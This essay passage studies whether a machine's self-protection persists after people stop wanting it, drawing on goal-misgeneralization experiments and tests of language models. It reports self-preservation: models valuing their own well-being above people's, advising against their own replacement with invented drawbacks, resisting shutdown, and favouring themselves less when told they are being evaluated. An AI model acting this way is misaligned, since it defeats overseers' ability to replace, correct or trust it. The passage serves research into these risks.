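Four weeks may also be too short. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up 114 adults a year after a five-week experiment in 2024. During the experiment, people who used a chatbot for emotional support became more attached to it but did not report more dependence. At the follow-up, people who had stronger motives for using AI in 2024 reported more problematic use, meaning use that they found hard to control and that interfered with the rest of their lives. What they used AI for explained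 problematic use better than how often they used it. Turning to AI to manage feelings was the main warning sign, even among people who had originally wanted help with practical tasks.

The sample is small, and people who were already struggling may have been more likely to turn to AI for comfort. Still, a robot that someone bought to do the ironing could gradually become the one they talk to at night, and its maker would miss the change if it tracked only hours of use.

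### What the remedies cost

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer could give a machine when people's preferences can change, and find a weakness in each.

| What the machine tries to satisfy | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| People's wishes at each moment | Rewards changing people early so that they are pleased later |
| Their wishes at the end | Ignores any objections they had before they changed |
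| Their wishes at the start | Holds them to views they may have outgrown |
| The wishes they would have had if the machine had done nothing | Gives up on helping them develop better ones |
| Their wishes at each moment, with no influence allowed | May leave the machine almost nothing to do |
| Their wishes right now, ignoring the future | Still allows influence that works at once |
| One set of wishes chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
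| Every set of wishes they might come to have | Often permits only inaction |

If the widower's robot judged outcomes by his earlier wishes, it would not count his later devotion as a success. But he might become fond of it simply because it has ironed his shirts well for ten years. If it still used his wishes from the day he bought it, it would give his attachment no weight and take risks with itself that could cause him grief. Its maker could have it reassess his wishes every January, but the new estimate would include any fondness it had produced by flattery during the year.

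Comparing his wishes with those he would have had if the machine had stayed idle works even less well here. Few people grow fond of an idle robot, so this rule would discard nearly all attachment value, including what the robot had earned honestly.

A designer could instead penalise influence. If the robot lost one point for every euro of attachment it caused, the 900-euro rise would no longer be worth pursuing. But the robot would also have a reason to be poor company, and it might stop greeting customers by name even if they liked the greeting. The penalty would do more harm in a teaching or therapy robot, since people use those in order to change.

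Making the machine short-sighted would prevent slow campaigns to win somebody over, but not the companion apps' tactics, which work within two minutes. It is safer to have the machine act only when every version of the person would approve, but Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, expect that a machine following this rule would often do nothing.

Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how a machine may change people. One, reflective endorsement, requires that a person looking back at the end would not much prefer a readily available alternative to what happened. This limit alone would allow a robot to change its owner so thoroughly that she no longer objected. They therefore add other limits, including one on conflict between a person's short-term wants and deeper values. If the widower enjoys his robot's conversation but values his friends, a robot that kept him at home every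 evening could exceed that limit. Somebody still has to decide how much conflict is too much, and the machine has to infer the widower's values from what he says and does.

Russell suggests asking people which ways of changing their preferences they accept, rather than which preferences they want to end up with. A family might accept any fondness for a household robot that comes from years of shared dinners, and reject any that comes from the robot pleading at the door. This approach seems the most promising for such a robot, because it allows attachment to grow without rewarding every way of producing it. But the robot could also influence which ways the family finds acceptable, so the family should state its views before the robot arrives.

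Designers can also measure dependence and have the machine become more distant when it rises. Questionnaires measure dependence with statements such as "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots", which *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) discusses in its study of young adults. But someone whose robot lifts them out of bed every morning has good reason to be upset when it fails, and needs a more reliable robot rather than a more distant one. A company could instead look for emotional use in its records, as Suh and colleagues suggest, but that would mean analysing people's most private conversations.

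More simply, the family with the cooking robot can switch it off for a weekend and see how they manage. At 60 euros a week, two days without it cost them about 17 euros, and they get some practice at cooking.

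## Can the protective behaviour outlast the wishes it came from?

A family that manages well without its robot for a weekend may decide it doesn't need one. If the robot's self-protection derives from the family's preferences, the robot should then take less care of itself. If it keeps guarding itself as carefully as before, it shows functional self-interest.

### Changing what people would lose

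The delivery robot's owner can test whether its caution comes from people's wishes by changing what those people would lose if it were damaged, then checking whether the robot changes how much it will give up to avoid damage.

| What changes | Loss to people (euros) | Most the robot should pay to avoid a 2% risk (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,050 | 41 |
| A free replacement has taken over its work | 100 | 2 |
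| It is obsolete, its owner will scrap it tonight, and nobody is fond of it any more | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody makes a robot that could replace it | 4,900 | 98 |
| Nobody is watching | 2,050 | 41 |

With the free replacement, only the 100 euros of attachment value remains, provided the old robot would sell for the same scrap price whole or broken. A robot acting on a fixed figure of 2,050 euros would pay up to 41 euros in every row.

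Telling a robot that it is obsolete isn't enough to end its self-protection. A newer model may be on sale while the owner still needs the old one for another five years, and the old one would then be right to stay careful. The owner also has to make clear that she would lose nothing if the robot were damaged.

The limit should also rise when people need the robot more. A robot that gives itself up at anyone's suggestion would pass the tests with a replacement or a scrapping date, but it would not be following people's wishes either.

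The limit should stay the same when nobody is watching, because a broken motor costs the owner as much in an empty basement as in a busy lobby. A robot that protects itself only in front of her is probably seeking her approval. She should repeat this test after she stops caring, since the robot might walk through puddles in front of her but still avoid them when she is away.

### Why steady wishes can't settle it

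As long as people's wishes stay the same, an observer can't tell a robot that follows them from one that doesn't. One robot might work out every morning what people would lose, while another uses a fixed figure of 2,050 euros that it picked up in training. If that figure matches people's losses, both robots make the same choices. An observer who starts out thinking the two explanations equally likely should still think so after a thousand deliveries, because both predicted every one of them.

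A single delivery after the wishes change is much more informative. Suppose a robot that follows its owner's wishes still takes a needless detour by mistake 10% of the time, and a robot with a fixed figure takes it 90% of the time. One detour then raises the probability that the robot has a fixed figure from 50% to 90%. A second raises it to nearly 99%, but only if the mistakes are independent. They aren't independent if the robot was never told about the change, because it will then make the same mistake at every puddle.

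The owner should therefore check whether the robot has understood. She could ask it what she would pay to repair it, or see whether it hands its round over to the replacement. If it answers "nothing" and still takes the detour, slow learning no longer explains the detour well.

### Misers and sailors

People often keep valuing something after their original reason has gone. John Stuart Mill gives the example of money in *Utilitarianism* (1863). He says money in itself is no more desirable than a heap of "glittering pebbles" and its worth lies in what it buys, but some people associate it so strongly with those things that they come to want it for itself. Mill adds that the wish to own money can keep growing while the wishes it could satisfy fade, and a miser like this would fail the tests above.

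Mill thought that people could come to love virtue in the same way, and he welcomed this because others can then rely on them. An engineer might want a robot's caution to be equally dependable. But Mill also says that the love of money, power or fame often makes a person harmful to others. A robot's attachment to its own survival seems closer to these than to the love of virtue, since the attachment would matter most when it conflicted with what people wanted.

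According to Mill, money that someone wants for itself has become part of that person's happiness. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore objects that this contradicts Mill's argument that people desire only pleasure. The objection doesn't refute Mill's observation about misers, but a robot's maker could not use Mill's defence. Keeping a robot intact doesn't become part of satisfying human preferences just because people once wanted it intact.

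The psychologist Gordon Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, argued that adult motives generally grow out of earlier ones and then stop depending on them, so that the remaining tie is "historical, not functional". A man who first went to sea to earn a living may now be a wealthy banker and still long for the sea. A good workman can't bring himself to do a sloppy job, even when careful work loses him money.

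He also cited experiments on animals. Rats that had learned a habit only because they were hungry often performed it when they were full. In another experiment, a researcher irritated rats' ears with collodion, a syrupy liquid that dries to a film. A month after the experiment began, the rats were still making many cleaning movements, although a microscope showed no irritation.

William McDougall, another psychologist, objected to Allport that if habits could become motives, people would walk or get dressed for the sake of it, since they have practised these things for years. Allport replied that only an unfinished skill or interest supplies its own drive, and that people use a perfected skill only when they have some other motive.

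This suggests another test for a robot. One that swerves at every puddle but does nothing else to protect itself may only have a habit, like a rat that keeps taking a long path after learning a shorter one. The robot has something more like a drive if, when its owner blocks the way around, it waits for the floor to dry or gets another robot to carry the parcel. Either would be functional self-interest if it persisted against the owner's wishes, but the drive is more dangerous because it can lead to behaviour nobody has seen before.

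### Planning afresh and storing the answer

An ideal planner would not come to value staying intact for its own sake. Before each choice, it would work out again what people would lose if it broke. Once they would lose nothing, it would make no effort to protect itself, even from hazards such as puddles that it had avoided many times before.

Engineers don't have ideal planners. They train a system by adjusting many internal settings until it behaves well, and those settings may store the habit of avoiding water without the reason for it. The habit may also last longer than an animal's. Allport says the rats kept to the long path "for a time", but a trained network whose settings no longer change can keep a habit indefinitely.

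Giving the system the ability to plan may not help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans using a learned measure of what is good. If that measure is biased, a better understanding of the world can make the system plan more competently towards the wrong goal. A robot that had learned to value its own survival at 2,050 euros might recompute its route at every puddle but never revise that value.

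### How correct training can teach the wrong goal

A robot could learn this figure even if its maker rewarded it correctly every time. Suppose the maker trains it in a simulated building where every puddle carries a 2% risk of destroying it, and its destruction always costs people 2,050 euros. The maker rewards it for whatever leaves people best off. The robot might learn to do what people want, or it might learn to value its own survival at 2,050 euros.

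| Situation | If it learned to do what people want | If it learned to stay intact |
|---|---|---|
| Training, with a 5-euro detour | Goes around | Goes around |
| Training, with a 60-euro detour | Goes through | Goes through |
| Later, when people would lose nothing, with a 5-euro detour | Goes through | Goes around |
| Later, when people would lose 10,000 euros, with a 60-euro detour | Goes around | Goes through |

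Both goals earn the same rewards in training, so the rewards can't favour one over the other. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if the same ways of behaving are best for both in every training situation. It proves that training in such an environment may produce a system that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere.

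Whether the protective behaviour outlasts the wishes it came from depends partly on which goal is easier to learn. A robot can detect water in its joints directly but has to infer what its owner wants, so staying intact may well be easier to learn.

The maker could add training days on which the owner no longer cares whether the robot is damaged. If one delivery in a hundred falls on such a day, and each needless detour costs 5 euros, a robot that had learned the goal of staying intact would do 5 cents worse per delivery on average. A training process that gets within 10 cents of the best possible average could leave that goal in place.

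*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for a high average can fail in this way, and proposes minimising the worst regret instead. Regret is how far a system falls short of the best it could have done. In the example, the regret on a scrapping day is 5 euros, and it counts in full during training however rare such days are. In simulated grid worlds, regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training but did not always find the ideal solution.

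### Mistaking the owner's means for her ends

A robot that learns by watching people, as Russell proposes, can also misread why they look after it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. Likewise, an owner who dries her robot's feet may care about the robot itself or only want her laundry done. If the robot wrongly assumes that she cares about it for its own sake, it will go on protecting itself after she buys a better machine.

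Marklund and colleagues use a small mathematical example, adapted here to a rescue robot, to show how much harm such a mistake can do. The robot waits 100 hours on average for an emergency, spends an hour on a maintenance check that loses people 1 point, and then spends another hour on a rescue that gains them 20. People gain a net 19 points every 102 hours, or about 0.19 an hour.

The robot has noticed that people always choose to have the check done, and it wrongly counts each hour of checking as worth 1 point in itself. By that measure, the normal cycle brings 21 points in 102 hours, or about 0.21 an hour, while staying in the workshop brings 1 point an hour. The robot therefore never leaves the workshop, and people lose a point every hour.

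They prove that a common method of learning from choices makes this mistake when people choose with the future in mind. Their proof that the outcome is this bad covers only their example, but they expect similar trouble wherever the real benefits come rarely and the means to them are always available. Self-protection fits that description, because a robot can nearly always find some way to be safer.

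This robot could still be purely altruistic, but it has a false belief about what people value, and it can keep that belief after people no longer have the wishes that led to it.

### Coins, keys and coloured shapes

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of systems that stay capable in new situations but pursue the wrong goal. The researchers trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which it had to avoid obstacles and reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the program generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the right-hand end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

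In another game used by Langosco and colleagues, the program needed keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key it could find made sense. The researchers then gave it mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It often went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures in a corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had.

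The keys resemble a robot's own safety, since both are useful only as a means to something else. But the game doesn't show whether the program wanted keys in any deeper sense than a rat wants to take the long path. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other goals could explain the behaviour in their experiments.

Looking inside a system may not show how it will behave either. One part of the CoinRun program chose its moves, and another estimated how good each position was. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the program rated the position just before the wall most highly, but it ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. A robot might likewise keep protecting itself even if its maker found that it gave its own safety a low score.

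More recent work is closer to the case of an owner who changes her mind. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained programs to find a coloured shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained copies of each program to find a different shape, and tested which of two objects the copies went to first. After the second round of training, the copies still favoured features of the original target, even when the new target lacked them.

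The order of training mattered too. When both goals were red, for instance, the second round strengthened the program's preference for red, and it learned to value the new shape much less than it otherwise would have. Similarly, a robot that spent months in a factory learning to stay intact before it met its owner might learn less about what she wanted, because staying intact would already earn it most of its rewards.

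In these runs, the old object did not appear in the second round, so nothing discouraged the programs from going to it. Brown and Young's results therefore apply best to an owner who stops caring about her robot but doesn't correct it. An owner who corrects it at every puddle might get rid of the old preference.

### How language models value themselves

Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, much of it by people who want to live, and they then receive further training on tasks. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 of them to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. A model had to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers put each question in both orders and gave every outcome an average value μ and a spread σ that best fitted the answers:

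P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ turns the difference between the two values into a probability. If the values are equal, the model chooses x half the time. If x's value is higher by an amount equal to the combined spread, the model chooses x about 84% of the time. The largest models were very consistent, and fewer than 1% of their choices among three outcomes formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

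To compare amounts of different things, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the value of N units of each:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Suppose a is always 1, and b is 2 for years of a model's own well-being and 1 for years of a person's. One year for the model is then worth about 2.7 years for the person. Using this method, Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AI systems above that of some people. Larger models were also more opposed to future changes in their values, though the researchers say this does not show that current models actively resist such changes.

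A purely altruistic machine would value its own well-being only as much as people valued it, so the GPT-4o result fits Russell's design poorly. But well-being is different from survival, and the researchers did not vary how much people wanted the model to continue, so their result can't show whether its self-protection would follow people's wishes.

The forced choice is another weakness. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated a related part of the study, in which Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. GPT-4o again valued lives unequally when it had to favour one country or the other, but when given a neutral option, it chose "no preference" for every pair of countries. The paper did not test how the model values its own well-being. That finding might survive a neutral option, but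 it needs the same check.

### Do models act on what they say?

Even a model's honest answer to a question about its values may not predict what it will do. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the general principles they state with their decisions in detailed scenarios.

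Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that the match between models' stated values and their choices depends heavily on how researchers ask. They had 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and compared the rankings with the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. Letting models answer "depends" or "equal preference" when they stated their values improved the match. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. But when models could also give these answers in the dilemmas, many did so nearly every time, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. A forced choice can therefore make a model appear to have a firm preference when it has none.

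Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, looked for trade-offs in a game played by eight models. Each model chose a number from 1 to 3 and scored that many points. In some versions, choosing 3 would also lead to the model's shutdown or deletion, with a severity from 0 to 10. A model that cared about surviving should choose 3 when the severity is 0 and switch to 2 as it rises. In other versions, the penalty was less computing power, tighter restrictions or more human oversight, or the model was offered free time for choosing 2.

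Across all six versions, only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and threat or reward showed a coherent trade-off, and 26 showed none. This counts against a strong, stable drive in those models. But the points were worth nothing and no model would actually be deleted for choosing 3, so a model could reasonably have treated the task as a puzzle about numbers.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose tasks and then carry them out. They object that the "revealed" choices in *Alignment Revisited* were hypothetical, since the model only imagined controlling a runaway trolley. The models they tested avoided long, tedious tasks and questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. These preferences were stronger and more coherent in more capable models, and training did not obviously explain many of them. The experiments did not involve survival, but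 they make it harder to argue that language models have no stable preferences.

### When a better replacement arrives

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, came closest to the replacement test. They gave 23 models 1,000 scenarios in which a company was considering replacing one AI system with another that scored up to five percentage points better on average. In each scenario, the model advised the company twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. The researchers counted how often a model advised keeping the old system when it was that system, but advised switching when it was the replacement.

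A model that judged only by the evidence would never do this. Thirteen of the 23 models did it in more than 40% of scenarios. Rates across all 23 ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast. Models often invented drawbacks to switching when they played the old system, but dismissed those drawbacks as minor when they played the replacement.

Switching systems has costs, so advice to keep the old one isn't always biased. Migliarini and colleagues therefore also asked models to judge as outsiders. In that role, the models often advised keeping the old system when the improvement was small, but changed their advice as it grew. When they advised as the replacement, their answers were usually close to those they gave as outsiders. In the most biased models, the inconsistency came mainly from advising against replacement when they were in the role of the system in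 use.

Small changes to the instructions made a large difference. One version of Qwen3-30B favoured itself in 76.6% of scenarios. Telling it to put the company's interests before its own lowered the rate to 48.3%, and telling it to accept replacement lowered the rate to 32.1%. In a version that reasons at length before answering, the instruction to accept replacement lowered the rate from 33.2% to 3.2%.

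Migliarini and colleagues take the remaining 32.1% as a sign that self-preservation competes with explicit instructions. It could also mean that a fairly small model follows instructions unreliably, which would fit the much lower figure for the version that reasons first. The roles may also have encouraged some of the bias, because a model playing the system in use might argue for that system as part of the role.

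The reasoning version also favoured itself less when the researchers told it that it was being evaluated, with the rate falling from 33.2% to 19.7%. The difference may be chance, because the original rate varied by about 15 percentage points between runs. A real difference would be worrying, because it would suggest that the machine behaves differently when it thinks nobody is watching.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate doesn't prove that its self-protection follows people's wishes either. In another test, which used real models' scores, it agreed to let almost any competitor replace it, including some with lower scores, so a company that followed its advice could end up with a worse system.

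### A task or a drive?

Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, and researchers dispute whether unclear instructions explain the resistance. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) warns that a model's choice to keep running in such a test does not show a motive or intention to preserve itself.

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) argues that when a capable system understands its situation and has access to tools, behaviour resembling self-preservation can be a side effect of simply pursuing its goals. If that is the cause, the behaviour should change when the task or the surroundings change.

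*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) expresses more concern that a lasting goal will form, because survival is an instrumental goal, as it was for the coffee robot. It adds that people may also deliberately give a machine such a goal, sometimes just to make it more like a person. According to *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro called self-protection a "drive" in 2008, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom described it in 2012 as a value that advanced agents would tend to share because it is useful.

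An owner could distinguish these explanations in two steps. First, she tells the delivery robot that the parcel no longer matters and that she doesn't mind losing the robot, but she leaves the order in its system. Later, she deletes the order.

| What guides the robot | The parcel no longer matters | She deletes the order |
|---|---|---|
| People's wishes | Stops protecting itself | Still doesn't protect itself |
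| The order as written | Protects itself | Stops protecting itself |
| A drive to survive | Protects itself | Protects itself |

A robot that follows the order as written has functional self-interest because it ignores what the person who gave the order now wants. But she can end that self-interest by deleting the order. A drive to survive would remain after the deletion, and it could give the robot the same reason to get around its off switch as a built-in bonus did in the off-switch game.

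The evidence from language models favours the task view so far. Their apparent self-preservation varied widely with the role, the wording and the available answers, which a stable drive should not do. But researchers have not yet put a model through both of the owner's steps. The experiments with keys and coloured shapes show that a learned preference can persist after its purpose is gone, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that preferences may become firmer as models improve. The weak trade-offs that Mikaelson and colleagues found in 2025 therefore offer little reassurance about later models.

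The remedy depends on why the robot protects itself. Clearer orders would help if it takes its task too literally. To prevent it from developing a drive to protect itself, its maker would have to vary people's wishes during training, so that they sometimes considered the robot worthless and sometimes irreplaceable. Langosco and colleagues' result with the coins suggests that even a little of this variation could help a lot.

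Migliarini and colleagues warn against training models to score well on their test, because this could hide the problem without removing its cause. A maker should therefore keep some situations out of training and save them for testing. If the robot has practised only with puddles, its maker can announce that the robot is due for scrapping and see what it does at an icy ramp.
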